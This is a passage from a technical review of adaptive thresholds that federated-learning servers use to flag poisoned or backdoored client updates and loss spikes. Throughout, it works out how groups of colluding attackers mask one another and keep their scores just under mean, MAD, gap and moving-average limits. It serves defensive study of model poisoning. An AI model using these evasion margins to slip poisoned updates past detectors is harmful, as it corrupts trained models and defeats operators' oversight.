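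Leaving a client's own score out of the estimate helps only slightly against a group of attackers. In the ten-score example, the estimate for each attacker still includes the other three. The remaining nine scores have a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 1.01, so the attacker lies 1.33 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.16, and the server still flags nobody at k = 1.5. At k = 3, two attackers with equal scores are enough to defeat the method in a round of ten, because neither can lie more than 2.67 standard deviations above the mean of the other nine scores.

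*A new graphical tool of outliers detection in regression models* (2007) describes the same weakness in regression, where methods that delete one observation at a time can miss multiple outliers. For a threshold on scores there is a simple reason. If a client lies z standard deviations above the ordinary mean, its leave-one-out score t is

$$t = \frac{n z}{\sqrt{(n-1)^2 - n z^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{n-1}}.$$

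The leave-one-out score always rises with z, so the method keeps the clients in the same order and is equivalent to using the ordinary rule with a smaller multiplier. With ten clients, a leave-one-out multiplier of 3 flags the same clients as an ordinary multiplier of 2.02. This also raises the false alarm rate. For ten honest clients with normal scores, a leave-one-out multiplier of 3 gives a rate of about 1.1%, compared with the 0.135% an operator might expect from the normal curve.

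### Removing clients and recomputing

Another remedy is to remove the clients above the threshold, recompute the mean and standard deviation from the rest, and repeat until no remaining client exceeds the threshold. This can defeat the tactic of sacrificing one client in the earlier example. At k = 0.5, the server removes the attacker at 30 in the first pass and the three at 3 in the second. At k = 1.5, it also removes the attacker at 30, but the other three stay because they are only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean. When all four attackers score 3, the server at k = 1.5 removes nobody in the first pass and stops.

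A small multiplier avoids that problem but causes a worse one. Each time the server removes high scores, the standard deviation shrinks and the threshold falls, so the server goes on to remove honest clients. At k = 0.5 in the ten-score example, it removes the four attackers, then the honest clients at 1.1 and 1.2, then the two at 1.0, then the one at 0.9, leaving one client. Even without an attack, the same procedure can remove nine of ten honest clients with similar scores.

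NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a software manual page from the US standards institute, describes a procedure by the statistician Bernard Rosner that continues even after a score fails to qualify as an outlier. The user sets an upper limit r on the number of outliers. At each of r steps, the procedure compares the deviation of the most extreme remaining score with a critical value, then removes that score whatever the result. It then finds the last step at which the deviation exceeded the critical value and declares every score removed through that step an outlier.

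NIST applies this procedure to 54 values. The largest lies 3.12 standard deviations from the mean, just below the critical value of 3.16 at the 5% level, so a test that stops at the first value below its critical value finds no outliers. The second-largest is also below its critical value. With those two removed, the third lies 3.18 standard deviations from the mean of the rest, above its critical value of 3.14, so the procedure declares all three outliers.

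With r = 4, Rosner's procedure also catches all four attackers in the ten-score example. Their deviations at successive steps are 1.16, 1.33, 1.61 and 2.24, and only the last exceeds its critical value, which is 2.02. With r = 3 it catches none of them, because it stops while the remaining attackers still mask each other. The operator must therefore guess a limit at least as large as the number of attackers. *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (2019) lists this as a drawback and also finds that the procedure misses many outliers close to the boundary of the normal range, where a careful attacker would want to be. The critical values assume normally distributed scores, and NIST describes their accuracy as reasonable only from about 15 observations. Many federated rounds between businesses would have fewer.

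### Adaptive federated averaging

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, built an iterative rule for federated training. They call it adaptive federated averaging. Its score is the cosine similarity between each client's model and the weighted average of the clients' models. The weights depend on each client's number of examples and on an estimate, from earlier rounds, of how likely the client is to send a good update. Each round proceeds as follows:

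1. Average the models of all clients still in the round, and compute each client's similarity to that average.
2. Compute the mean, median and standard deviation σ of the similarities.
3. If the mean is below the median, remove every client whose similarity is below the median − kσ. Otherwise, remove every client whose similarity is above the median + kσ.
4. Raise k and repeat from step 1 until a pass removes nobody.

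The comparison in step 3 shows which side the outliers are probably on. Most attackers have unusually low similarity, but a group with very large updates can pull the average so close to itself that its members have the highest similarity. (The paper's text prints the inequality for that case backwards, but its algorithm has the version given here.) In the experiments, k starts at 2, and Muñoz-González and colleagues raise it by 0.5 after each pass to limit false alarms and keep repeated passes from removing more and more honest clients.

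The tests covered four datasets with 10 and 100 clients, 30% of them bad. The bad clients sent random models, trained on wrong labels or had noisy inputs. With three of ten clients mislabelling handwritten digits, the method's error was 2.96%, compared with 2.80% without an attack and 8.48% for ordinary federated averaging. The server also permanently blocks clients with a poor record. It blocked every bad client on three datasets. On the fourth, CIFAR-10, it blocked only 20% of the clients with noisy inputs in the ten-client test and 2.7% in the 100-client test, though their presence barely affected accuracy. The clients received equal shares of randomly split data, so honest updates probably differed much less than they would in most deployments.

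With the median as the centre of the threshold, a minority of attackers can't move that centre far towards their own scores, but they can still inflate σ. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that a distance can replace the cosine similarity, so the rule can be applied to the ten-score example. The median is 1.15, and at k = 2 the threshold is 3.23. The server flags none of the four attackers and stops after one pass. If one attacker is replaced by an honest client with a score of 1.0, the threshold falls to 2.99 and the server flags the remaining three, whose scores exceed the threshold by less than 0.01.

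Four attackers among ten clients can't all lie more than 1.94 standard deviations from the median, or 2.04 if σ uses the divisor n. For three attackers, the limits are 2.12 and 2.24. The 30% share of attackers in the experiments is therefore close to the largest that the starting value of k = 2 can handle in a round of ten. Raising k also weakens later passes. If the first pass removes one sacrificed attacker out of four, k rises to 2.5 for the remaining nine clients. The other three attackers can't all lie more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the median, so at least one of them always survives that pass.

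A threshold that resists masking needs a robust measure of spread as well as a robust centre. *Defending the Edge* (2025), which describes a defence against backdoors, uses the median and the interquartile range, the gap between the scores a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ordered list. The median is stable while attackers are fewer than half of the clients. The paper describes the interquartile range as equally stable, but once attackers with high scores make up more than about a quarter of the clients, the upper quartile is one of their scores, and they can widen the range as far as they like.

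## Thresholds from medians, quantiles and attack-free runs

A server can limit the effect of extreme scores on the threshold by replacing both the mean and the standard deviation with medians. The centre becomes the median of the round's scores. For the spread, the server measures how far each score lies from that median and takes the median of those distances, which is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The threshold is

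$$\text{median} + k \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all scores lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. If there are many honest scores and they are normally distributed, k = 3 gives the same false alarm rate as a three-standard-deviation rule, 0.135%.

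In the earlier ten-score example, with six honest clients between 0.8 and 1.2 and four attackers at 3, the median is 1.15. The honest scores differ from the median by 0.05 to 0.35 and the attackers' scores by 1.85, so the MAD is 0.30. At k = 3 the threshold is 2.48, and the server flags only the four attackers. The threshold would still be 2.48 if the attackers scored 300.

The attackers have some influence on the threshold, because their scores change which honest scores fall in the middle. The six honest clients alone would give a threshold of 1.44, but four attackers who all scored 2.4 would raise it enough to pass. The table shows the same effect in a large round, where honest scores are normal and the attackers all score far above them.

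| Malicious share | Threshold at k = 3, in honest standard deviations above the honest mean |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 6.1 |
| 40% | 9.6 |

A MAD threshold also varies more from round to round. When scores are normally distributed, the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many clients as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally well. In a round of ten clients, the MAD will sometimes be much too small, and the server will then flag honest clients.

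Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, replaced only the centre. Their server trains each client's model in reverse on clean data, so that its loss rises. Backdoored models lose the main task faster, because the parameters that hold the backdoor do little on clean inputs. The score is the accumulated loss minus the round's median, divided by the ordinary standard deviation. They tested several cut-offs with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and averaged the results over three backdoor attacks:

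| k | Honest models rejected | Malicious models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.8% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 95.3% |

Masking explains much of the jump between k = 1 and k = 1.5. Four attackers among 20 clients can't all score more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the median, and they approach this limit only when their scores are nearly identical. Xu and colleagues chose k = 1, which worked well here but leaves little room for error.

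### When attackers reach half, or the MAD is zero

The median and the MAD both fail once half the scores are malicious. Suppose five honest clients score 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and five attackers score 3. The median is 2.1, halfway between the highest honest score and the attackers' score, and the MAD is 0.9. The threshold at k = 3 is 6.1, so every attacker passes. If the attackers scored 300, the threshold would be about 815.

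Attackers can reach this limit in some rounds through random selection, even when they are a minority of all clients. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the server randomly draws 10 clients per round, this happens in about 1.8% of rounds.

When more than half the scores are identical, the MAD is zero and the threshold equals the median for any k. The server then flags every client above the median, however small the difference. This is most likely when a score can take only a few values, such as the number of test images a model gets right. Designers usually switch to the standard deviation in such rounds, which makes masking possible again.

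### TinyGuard

*TinyGuard* applies a MAD threshold to a "fingerprint" of each update, which is a short list of statistics. The list contains three kinds of norm, each layer's share of the update's length, the mean, variance and skewness of the entries, the share of entries close to zero, and the largest entries' share of the total size. The server takes the median of each statistic across clients and scores each client by its fingerprint's distance from those medians.

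The server flags scores above the median + k × MAD, without the factor 1.4826 that scales the MAD to a standard deviation for normal data. The paper recommends k between 2 and 3, which corresponds to only 1.35 to 2.02 standard deviations. Most of its threshold tests use k = 2.5, or 1.69 standard deviations. If honest scores were normal, the server would flag 4.6% of them at that setting, or about two of every 50 clients in a round without an attack. The paper states that without an attack the filter removes no honest clients and matches the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging, but it doesn't report how many clients were flagged. As with the mean threshold of Li, Cheng and colleagues, unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out regular false alarms.

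The test of k used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 50 clients, ten of which were malicious and reversed the sign of their updates. Detection precision was 0.800 at k = 2.5, 0.798 at k = 5 and 0.800 at k = 10. It also stayed close to 0.80 with 100 and 150 clients and with more skewed data. *TinyGuard* concludes that k needs no careful tuning.

If precision has its usual meaning, one in five flagged clients is honest. A server that caught all ten attackers would also flag two or three of the 40 honest clients each round, a false alarm rate of about 6%. Raising k from 2.5 to 10 moves the threshold from 1.7 to 6.7 standard deviations, which should remove nearly all the false alarms and push precision towards 1, unless the same few honest clients have extreme scores.

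The paper doesn't define precision, and 80% of the clients in these tests were honest. A server that flagged no clients would classify 80% of them correctly, whatever the value of k or the number of clients. If the reported figure is the share of correct decisions, it may reflect no detection at all. This is more plausible because the attack reverses an update without changing its size, which leaves its norms, layer shares and near-zero entries unchanged. Only the mean and skewness change, and they are probably tiny next to the norms. The paper reports neither the share of attackers caught nor the false alarm rate, which would show whether the server was detecting attackers. At k = 2.5, the model reached only 67.8% accuracy, compared with 95.3% in the paper's main comparison, which had the same attack and number of attackers. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

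### Peer-relative screening

A second design, in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026), adds each client's update to the current model separately and records the change in accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. The server compares each change with the round's median, because requiring every update to improve accuracy would exclude many honest clients with unusual data. It rejects an update if its change in accuracy is more than 3.5 × 1.4826 × MAD below the median.

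An update must also pass a quality test, with a fixed cut-off of 0.55, that compares its direction and length with those of the round's median update. By the paper's formula, an update of ordinary length fails if it points more than about 84 degrees away from the median update, and one more than 2.1 times the median length fails whatever its direction.

Shrestha and Joshi ran 100 rounds on MNIST, drawing ten of 50 clients each time. In the attacked runs, ten of the 50 trained on wrong labels. The last column follows from the other two and the 20% share of attackers:

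| Setting | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected | Share of rejected updates that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, α = 0.5 | 10.1% | – | – |
| Attack, α = 0.5 | 9.7% | 95.8% | 71% |
| Attack, α = 0.1 | 23.1% | 88.6% | 49% |

If the accuracy changes were normal and the spread well estimated, a cut-off of 3.5 would reject about one honest update in 4,300, but the actual rate was one in ten. Many of those rejections may have come from the quality test or from noise in a MAD computed from ten scores, but the paper doesn't report the effects of the two tests separately or results for other cut-offs. Rescaling by the round's own MAD did not keep the false alarm rate steady when the data became more skewed. The same settings then rejected more than twice as many honest updates and missed more attackers.

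The scores are coarse because accuracy on 1,000 images changes in steps of 0.001. If the MAD is one image, the server rejects any update that gets at least six more images wrong than the median update. If the MAD is zero, the server uses the standard deviation instead, with a minimum of 0.001. In a round of ten updates with a MAD of zero, however, no score can be more than 3.42 standard deviations below the median. The cut-off is 3.5, so the accuracy test rejects no updates, leaving only the quality test.

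### Cut-offs from attack-free runs

An operator can run the training without attackers, record the honest scores and set the cut-off at a high quantile of them, instead of deriving k from the normal distribution. A cut-off at the 98% quantile gives a 2% false alarm rate whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as honest scores in deployment follow the same distribution as in the attack-free runs.

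Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, calibrate a detector this way. Like Xu and colleagues, they train each client's model in reverse and measure how much its loss rises, but they use only ten clean images, which the server reuses for 12 steps. Reverse training disturbs the running averages that some layers keep of their inputs, so the server resets these before measuring the loss. It then subtracts the round's median and divides by 1.4826 × MAD, or by the standard deviation if the MAD is zero. The centre and spread therefore adapt every round, while the multiplier comes from calibration.

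The 98% quantile in the attack-free runs was 2.03. A normal distribution would give 2.05, so assuming normality would have given almost the same cut-off in this setting. This match is only weak evidence that the assumption holds for the more extreme scores that matter at k = 3.

The cut-off was tested in separate runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with 16 honest and four malicious clients in every round. The server rejected 95.2% of the malicious updates and 1.65% of the honest ones. Over 100 rounds, that comes to about 19 missed attacks and 26 false alarms. The false alarm rate was slightly below the 2% target, possibly because the attackers raised the median and the MAD. The backdoors worked 0.53% of the time on average, compared with 99.3% without a defence.

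Kim and colleagues also changed the conditions without recalibrating. Using three other sets of ten images made little difference, with false alarm rates between 1.4% and 2.05%. Switching to the CIFAR-10 dataset and ResNet18 network had a much larger effect, raising the backdoors' average success rate to 26%. The threshold may no longer have suited the scores, or the scores may have separated the clients less well. The paper doesn't report the missed detection and false alarm rates for this setting, which would help distinguish these explanations. Backdoors still succeeded less often than against Xu and colleagues' method, where the rate was 49% with 500 images and 80% with ten.

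The quantile is also less certain than one would expect from the number of scores. One attack-free run with 20 clients and 100 rounds gives 2,000 scores, of which 40 lie above the 98% quantile. One unusual client contributes 100 of these scores, so it could account for all 40. A group with no unusual clients, or with three, would need a different threshold.

Calibrating on the early rounds of a real deployment is also difficult because nobody can confirm that those rounds are free of attackers. If more than 2% of the scores come from malicious clients and those scores are the highest, the 98% quantile will be one of them.

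### Accepting clients until a gap appears

Some detectors look for a break between honest and malicious scores instead of measuring the spread. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) introduces one to replace the threshold in *FedCAM*, an earlier defence by Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues. *FedCAM* uses the round's mean score as its threshold, as Li, Cheng and colleagues did. Ben Ghali and colleagues object that this wrongly flags almost half the clients when nobody attacks, and can let attackers through when extreme scores raise the mean. Bellafqira and colleagues had tested *FedCAM* only on clients with similar data, where losing half of them harms the model less.

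The score in both defences is the error of an autoencoder that tries to reconstruct the internal responses of a client's model to a small set of images. *FL-CLEANER* then selects clients as follows:

1. Sort the clients by score and accept the one with the lowest.
2. Set the largest permitted gap to 0.3 times the difference between the round's highest and lowest scores.
3. Accept the next client if its score exceeds the last accepted score by no more than that gap.
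4. At the first larger gap, stop and reject all the remaining clients.

The ten scores above have a range of 2.2, and the permitted gap is 0.66. The server accepts the six honest clients and stops at the gap of 1.8 between them and the attackers. In the earlier clean round, with ten honest scores between 0.8 and 1.2, the permitted gap is 0.12. No two neighbouring scores differ by more than 0.1, so the server accepts all ten clients.

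Ben Ghali and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Of the 100 clients, 30% were malicious, and half of all clients took part in each round. Against four attacks meant to ruin the model, the server rejected every malicious update and no honest ones. Without an attack, it rejected fewer than 1% of honest updates. Attackers with high scores widen the range and therefore the permitted gap, which may be why the false alarms occurred only in clean runs.

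The low false alarm rate may not carry over to smaller rounds. With 50 clients, honest scores are usually close enough that a gap of 30% of the range is rare. With ten clients whose scores are drawn uniformly at random, such a gap appears in about half of all clean rounds. With four or fewer, it always appears unless the scores are all equal, because there are at most three gaps and the largest must be at least a third of the range. The server rejects every client above the gap, so a gap near the bottom does the most damage, and one just above the lowest score leaves only one client.

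One extreme score can also hide others. If one of the four attackers scores 30 and the other three score 3, the permitted gap grows to 8.8 and the server accepts those three. The MAD threshold stays at 2.48 and flags all four.

### Quantiles of update norms in deployed software

The most widely available adaptive thresholds are limits on update norms, built mainly for privacy and protection against corrupted data. In the simplest form, the server sets the next round's limit to the median norm of the current round, as in *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026). Clients then scale down any update whose norm exceeds the limit. If norms change little between rounds, this shrinks the updates of about half the honest clients. Removing that many honest updates would be unacceptable.

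Andrew and colleagues found a way to follow a quantile without collecting the norms. Each client reports a single bit, which is 1 if its update's norm is within the current limit C. The server averages the bits to get the share of updates within the limit, $\bar b$, and adjusts C towards the target quantile γ (here a share of clients, unrelated to the cosine threshold in CustodianFL):

$$C \leftarrow C\,\exp\!\big(-\eta(\bar b - \gamma)\big)$$

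η sets how fast C adjusts. With γ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, C falls by about 6% if 80% of the updates are within the limit, and rises by about 10.5% if none are. The server adds noise to the average to protect the clients' privacy.

A huge norm counts no more than one just above the limit, so attackers can't inflate C through the size of their updates. They can still move it through the bits they report. If 30% of clients always report 0, a limit aimed at the median settles at the 71st percentile of honest norms. If they always report 1, it settles near the 29th percentile, and most honest clients have to shrink their updates. A higher target quantile makes C easier to push up. With γ = 0.8, attackers who make up more than 20% of the clients can raise C indefinitely.

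TensorFlow Federated, Google's open-source library for federated training, includes two adaptive limits on the norms of updates. According to TensorFlow's *robust aggregator* documentation, the first replaces extremely large updates with zeros to guard against data corruption, and the second clips moderately large ones by scaling them down. Both are on by default. The clipping limit follows the 80th percentile of norms. The zeroing limit adapts quickly to a value somewhat above the largest norms so far, and TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* gives its formula as an estimated quantile × a multiplier + a fixed increment. With a multiplier of 2 and an increment of 1, a quantile of 3 gives a limit of 7. Without this margin above the quantile, the server would discard a fixed share of honest updates every round. The library also reports how many updates it zeroed, so an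 operator can watch for a sudden rise.

The same two limits are available with secure aggregation, according to TensorFlow's *secure aggregator* page. The server can't inspect individual updates, so the clients have to apply the limits themselves. That works for faulty data on an honest client's device, but a malicious client could skip the limits unless the protocol checks that they were applied.

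Google's engineers tried quantile tracking on the language models behind the Gboard keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a German next-word model that made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds with the adaptive limit. The privacy noise grows with the limit, so the engineers recommend starting with a small limit. In another run the estimate settled, and they used it to choose a fixed limit of 5.

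## Detecting a spike in held-out loss with a moving average and a variance

When a server can't rely on comparing clients with one another, it can still compare the averaged model's held-out loss with its own past. Behfar and Mortier do this for each of their replicas, flagging one when its loss jumps above its moving average by more than an allowance based on the variance. A standard way to compute such a threshold is:

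1. After round $t$, measure the held-out loss $L_t$.
2. Flag the round if $L_t > m_{t-1} + k\sqrt{v_{t-1}}$, where $m$ and $v$ are the moving average and variance of the losses up to the previous round.
3. Decide whether $L_t$ should enter the history.
4. If so, update the average and then use the old average to update the variance:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,L_t, \qquad v_t = \beta\, v_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,(L_t - m_{t-1})^2$$

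The decay factor β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.9, the newest loss has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. This average is as noisy as a plain average of the last 19 rounds and lags equally far behind a steady trend.

Suppose the average starts at 2.00 and the standard deviation √v at 0.05, with β = 0.9 and k = 3:

| Round | Held-out loss | Average so far | Standard deviation so far | Threshold | Flagged |
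|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 2.000 | 0.050 | 2.150 | No |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.003 | 0.048 | 2.148 | No |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.999 | 0.048 | 2.142 | Yes |

If the server adds the 2.50 to the history, the average rises to 2.05 and the standard deviation to 0.165. The threshold for round 4 is then 2.54, so a second loss of 2.50 would pass. At these settings, a bigger spike that lies D above the average raises the next threshold to at least about 1.05D above that same average, so a second spike of equal size would also pass. This is masking again, but across rounds instead of across clients.

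The server also has to test the loss before it updates the two statistics. If it updates them first, the average and variance already include the spike, and the spike can never be more than β/√(1 − β) standard deviations above the average. At β = 0.9 that limit is 2.85, the same as for one client among ten, so a rule with k = 3 would never flag anything.

### Too few past rounds

The false alarm rate of 0.135% at k = 3 assumes that the server knows the true mean and standard deviation of the loss. Early in training it has to estimate both from a handful of rounds. If it uses the plain mean and variance of n past losses, and the noise is independent and normal, the false alarm rate is

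$$P\!\left(T_{n-1} > \frac{k}{\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right),$$

where $T_{n-1}$ follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root allows for error in the mean, and the t distribution allows for error in the standard deviation.

| Past rounds | False alarm rate at k = 3 | k needed for a rate of 0.135% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.94% | 4.3 |
| 25 | 0.36% | 3.4 |
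| 100 | 0.18% | 3.1 |

With five past rounds, the server raises about 19 times as many false alarms as the normal curve predicts. With a moving average at β = 0.9, the false alarm rate stays at roughly 0.4% however long the training lasts. This is well above the normal curve's prediction because the average effectively covers only 19 rounds.

Raising k for the early rounds fixes the false alarms but makes real changes hard to detect. *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables* (Quesenberry, 1993) simulated industrial control charts whose limits allow for the small sample in this way. In the simulations, the mean rose by one standard deviation, and a chart based on a moving average had 30 observations in which to detect the change. It succeeded 98% of the time when the mean and standard deviation were known in advance. When they were estimated from earlier observations, it succeeded 14% of the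 time with five observations, 31% with ten and 91% with 100. The same chart gives a false alarm in about 4% of 30-observation stretches without a change, so a detection rate of 14% is not much better than having no detector.

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) gives 100 to 125 observations as the usual guideline for setting up a control chart. Few federated experiments have that many rounds to spare. Han and colleagues trained for 100 rounds, and Behfar and Mortier report 20. A server normally flags nothing while it collects its first losses, so an attack already under way becomes part of the baseline.

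### A falling loss hides spikes

In a healthy run the held-out loss falls, so an average of past losses overestimates the current loss. If the loss falls by δ each round, the overestimate is δ/(1 − β), which is 0.2 for δ = 0.02 and β = 0.9.

The variance makes this worse because the formula measures each loss against the lagging average, so every round adds a deviation of about 0.2 even without noise. The standard deviation settles at 0.2, and at k = 3 the threshold lies 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.8 above the trend. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, a spike of 0.06 would reach the threshold on a level curve, but here the spike has to be about 13 times as large.

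A shorter memory reduces the lag. At β = 0.5 the threshold is only 0.16 above the trend, but the average is based on the equivalent of three rounds, which causes false alarms. At β = 0.98 the threshold is 4.0 above the trend, which is more than the whole loss for many models.

The server can avoid the lag by testing the change in loss from one round to the next, $L_t - L_{t-1}$. On a steady decline the changes vary around −0.02. Each change contains the noise of two rounds, so its standard deviation is √2 × 0.02, or 0.028, and a spike has to reach only 0.085 above the trend to be flagged. However, the test flags a jump only in the round where it happens, even if the loss stays high afterward, and it may miss a gradual climb because no single change is large enough.

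The server can also test residuals, the differences between each loss and a forecast of it. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* describes using the previous moving average as the forecast, or a fuller time-series model where that forecast is poor. On the steady decline, the residuals from the moving average centre on −0.2. If the server keeps a second moving average for the residuals and measures their variance around it, the lag cancels out, and a spike of 0.062 is enough to trigger an alarm.

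This works as long as the decline is steady. If the loss suddenly levels off, perhaps because the operator lowers the learning rate, the residuals rise faster than their average. By the third round of level loss, we expect them to be about 0.05 above it, so an ordinary fluctuation of one standard deviation can set off an alarm.

### Correlated losses and small held-out sets

Each round starts from the previous round's model, so a loss that is slightly high in one round tends to be slightly high in the next. The loss therefore varies less over a short run of rounds than over a longer period, and the server underestimates the variance when it computes it from a short run.

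Suppose the correlation between neighbouring losses is 0.8, falling to 0.64 two rounds apart and so on. The variance computed from five past losses is, on average, only 34% of the true variance. The next loss also stays closer to the average of those five than it would if losses were independent, but not by enough to compensate. Its expected squared distance from that average is 1.9 times the expected variance estimate, compared with 1.2 times for independent losses. The server therefore raises false alarms even more often than the rates in the small-sample table.

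Testing the round-to-round changes in loss, rather than the losses themselves, also helps when neighbouring losses are correlated. If that correlation is 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation 0.63 times that of the losses, and the correlation between neighbouring changes is only −0.1. With independent noise, testing changes hurts because it adds noise and creates a correlation of −0.5 between neighbouring changes. The better score therefore depends on the run, and an operator can choose it by measuring the correlation between losses in earlier attack-free runs.

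The size of the held-out set determines part of the noise. If the losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 1.0, the average over 100 examples has a standard error of 0.1. A server that draws 100 new examples every round will miss most spikes below 0.3 at k = 3. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.01 and the limit is about 0.03 if there is no other noise. The server can instead reuse the same examples in every round, which takes less computation. The sampling error is then largely the same each time and mostly cancels when the server compares rounds. But a small fixed set may contain none of the inputs on which the model got worse.

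### Smoothing, delay and the time between false alarms

Engineers who monitor factory processes have studied the choice of decay factor for decades. Their moving-average charts differ from the spike rule in one respect: they test the moving average itself, not the newest value. An alarm sounds when the average drifts too far from a fixed target. For independent values with standard deviation σ, the average has a standard deviation of

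$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}, \qquad \lambda = 1-\beta,$$

so a heavily smoothed average can have a much tighter limit. At λ = 0.1 its standard deviation is 0.23σ.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated how long such charts take to respond. They assumed normal, independent values with a known mean and standard deviation, and set each chart's limits so that false alarms were 500 observations apart on average. The table gives the average number of observations until an alarm after a lasting shift:

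| Weight of the newest value (λ) | Shift of 0.5σ | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 2σ | Shift of 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 201 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 48.2 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.10 | 31.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.03 | 29.3 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

At λ = 1, the chart works like the spike rule with a perfect baseline, testing each value alone. It detects a rise of three standard deviations in about two rounds but takes 55 rounds to detect a lasting rise of one. Smoothing cuts the 55 rounds to about ten but slows the response to large shifts. The best weight λ is 0.12 to 0.15 for detecting a shift of one standard deviation and 0.66 to 0.70 for a shift of three.

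Lucas and Saccucci show that the waiting time for a false alarm is close to a geometric distribution, in which the chance of an alarm is the same in every round. With an average of 500 rounds between false alarms, about 10% of attack-free runs would therefore have one within the first 50 rounds.

They also describe a combined chart that tests the average as usual and also flags any single value more than 4 to 4.5 standard deviations from the target. A server could use this to catch both a one-round spike and a small, lasting rise, which a patient attacker might aim for. The server would have to chart residuals, since a falling loss has no fixed target.

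Starting the average halfway between the target and the limit helps detect problems that are present from the start. At λ = 0.1, this reduces the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.3 observations to 6.9, but it also shortens the average time to a false alarm from 500 observations to 468. The method needs a known target, so it doesn't help a server that is still estimating its baseline.

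### Spikes without an attacker: EDiT and ZClip

Loss also spikes without an attack, and a threshold on the loss can't distinguish these spikes from ones an attack causes. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PaLM's developers saw more than 20 loss spikes while training the 540-billion-parameter language model. Replaying the same data did not reliably reproduce a spike, so they suspected that spikes came from rare combinations of particular data and the state of the optimiser. The developers of another model, with 65 billion parameters, distinguished benign spikes, where training recovers by itself, from malignant ones, where it diverges.

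Large batches dilute bad data, and Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *EDiT* that spikes become a bigger problem when each machine trains separately on smaller batches. In EDiT, groups of processors (workers) train copies of a language model, typically for 128 steps, and then combine their updates, much as in federated averaging but inside a data centre.

EDiT applies the moving-average rule to the norm of each worker's update, one module of the network at a time. It tracks the moving mean and standard deviation of each worker's norms, giving the newest value a weight of 0.02. It excludes an update if its norm is more than k standard deviations above that worker's mean, where k is typically 3. No updates are excluded during a warm-up period. If every worker's update is excluded, EDiT restores the parameters to their last synchronised values. Otherwise, it combines the remaining updates,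 giving less weight to those with larger norms, and caps the norm of the result at a fixed limit.

Cheng and colleagues tested the parts of this procedure on a private dataset of mixed quality. Removing only the anomaly test made training less stable and the final model worse, and removing all three parts produced clear spikes. They measured how well the model predicted text, not how many flags were justified, and the experiments included no attackers. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes using EDiT and its anomaly test at larger scale, to train the 300-billion-parameter language model Ling. A federated server would struggle to use this method because EDiT needs a history for every worker, and phones may appear too rarely to build one.

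ZClip checks the gradient norm of a single model at every training step. It collects 25 norms as a warm-up, then keeps a moving mean and variance with a decay factor of 0.97. When a norm is z standard deviations above the mean and z exceeds k, ZClip scales the gradient down so that its norm is k²/z standard deviations above the mean. With the default k = 2.5, a norm five standard deviations above the mean is reduced to 1.25 standard deviations above it, and a norm ten above is reduced to 0.625.

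In tests on a language model with one billion parameters, Kumar and colleagues counted 12 loss spikes without clipping, six with a fixed limit and none with ZClip. ZClip runs had no spikes with multipliers from 1.5 to 3 or decay factors from 0.90 to 0.99, and one spike each with multipliers of 3.5 and 4. The difference between zero spikes and one is too small to show that a multiplier of 2.5 is better than 4, and the final losses were also close, between 2.18 and 2.20.

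The ZClip paper also tested whether gradient norms were normally distributed within windows of 135 steps. Early in training they were not, and had a longer upper tail. In a later window the test gave a p-value of 0.0508, which narrowly failed to reject normality at the usual 5% level and so is weak support. ZClip doesn't need much stronger support, because a false alarm only shrinks one gradient among about 12,000. A mistake does far more harm when a server discards a whole round or excludes a client, so ZClip's multiplier is a poor guide to setting the server's threshold. Its warm-up is a poor guide too, because 25 steps are about 0.2% of ZClip's run but a quarter of a federated run of 100 rounds.

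### Whether a flagged loss enters the history

In the numerical run at the start, suppose the loss stays at 2.50 after round 3. If the server includes flagged losses in the moving average and variance, it raises only one alarm, because the threshold has then moved to 2.54. After 22 rounds the average has covered 90% of the rise, and the server treats the damaged model's loss as normal. Quesenberry found that charts that estimate their own baseline behave the same way, eventually settling back into the pattern of a stable process after a shift.

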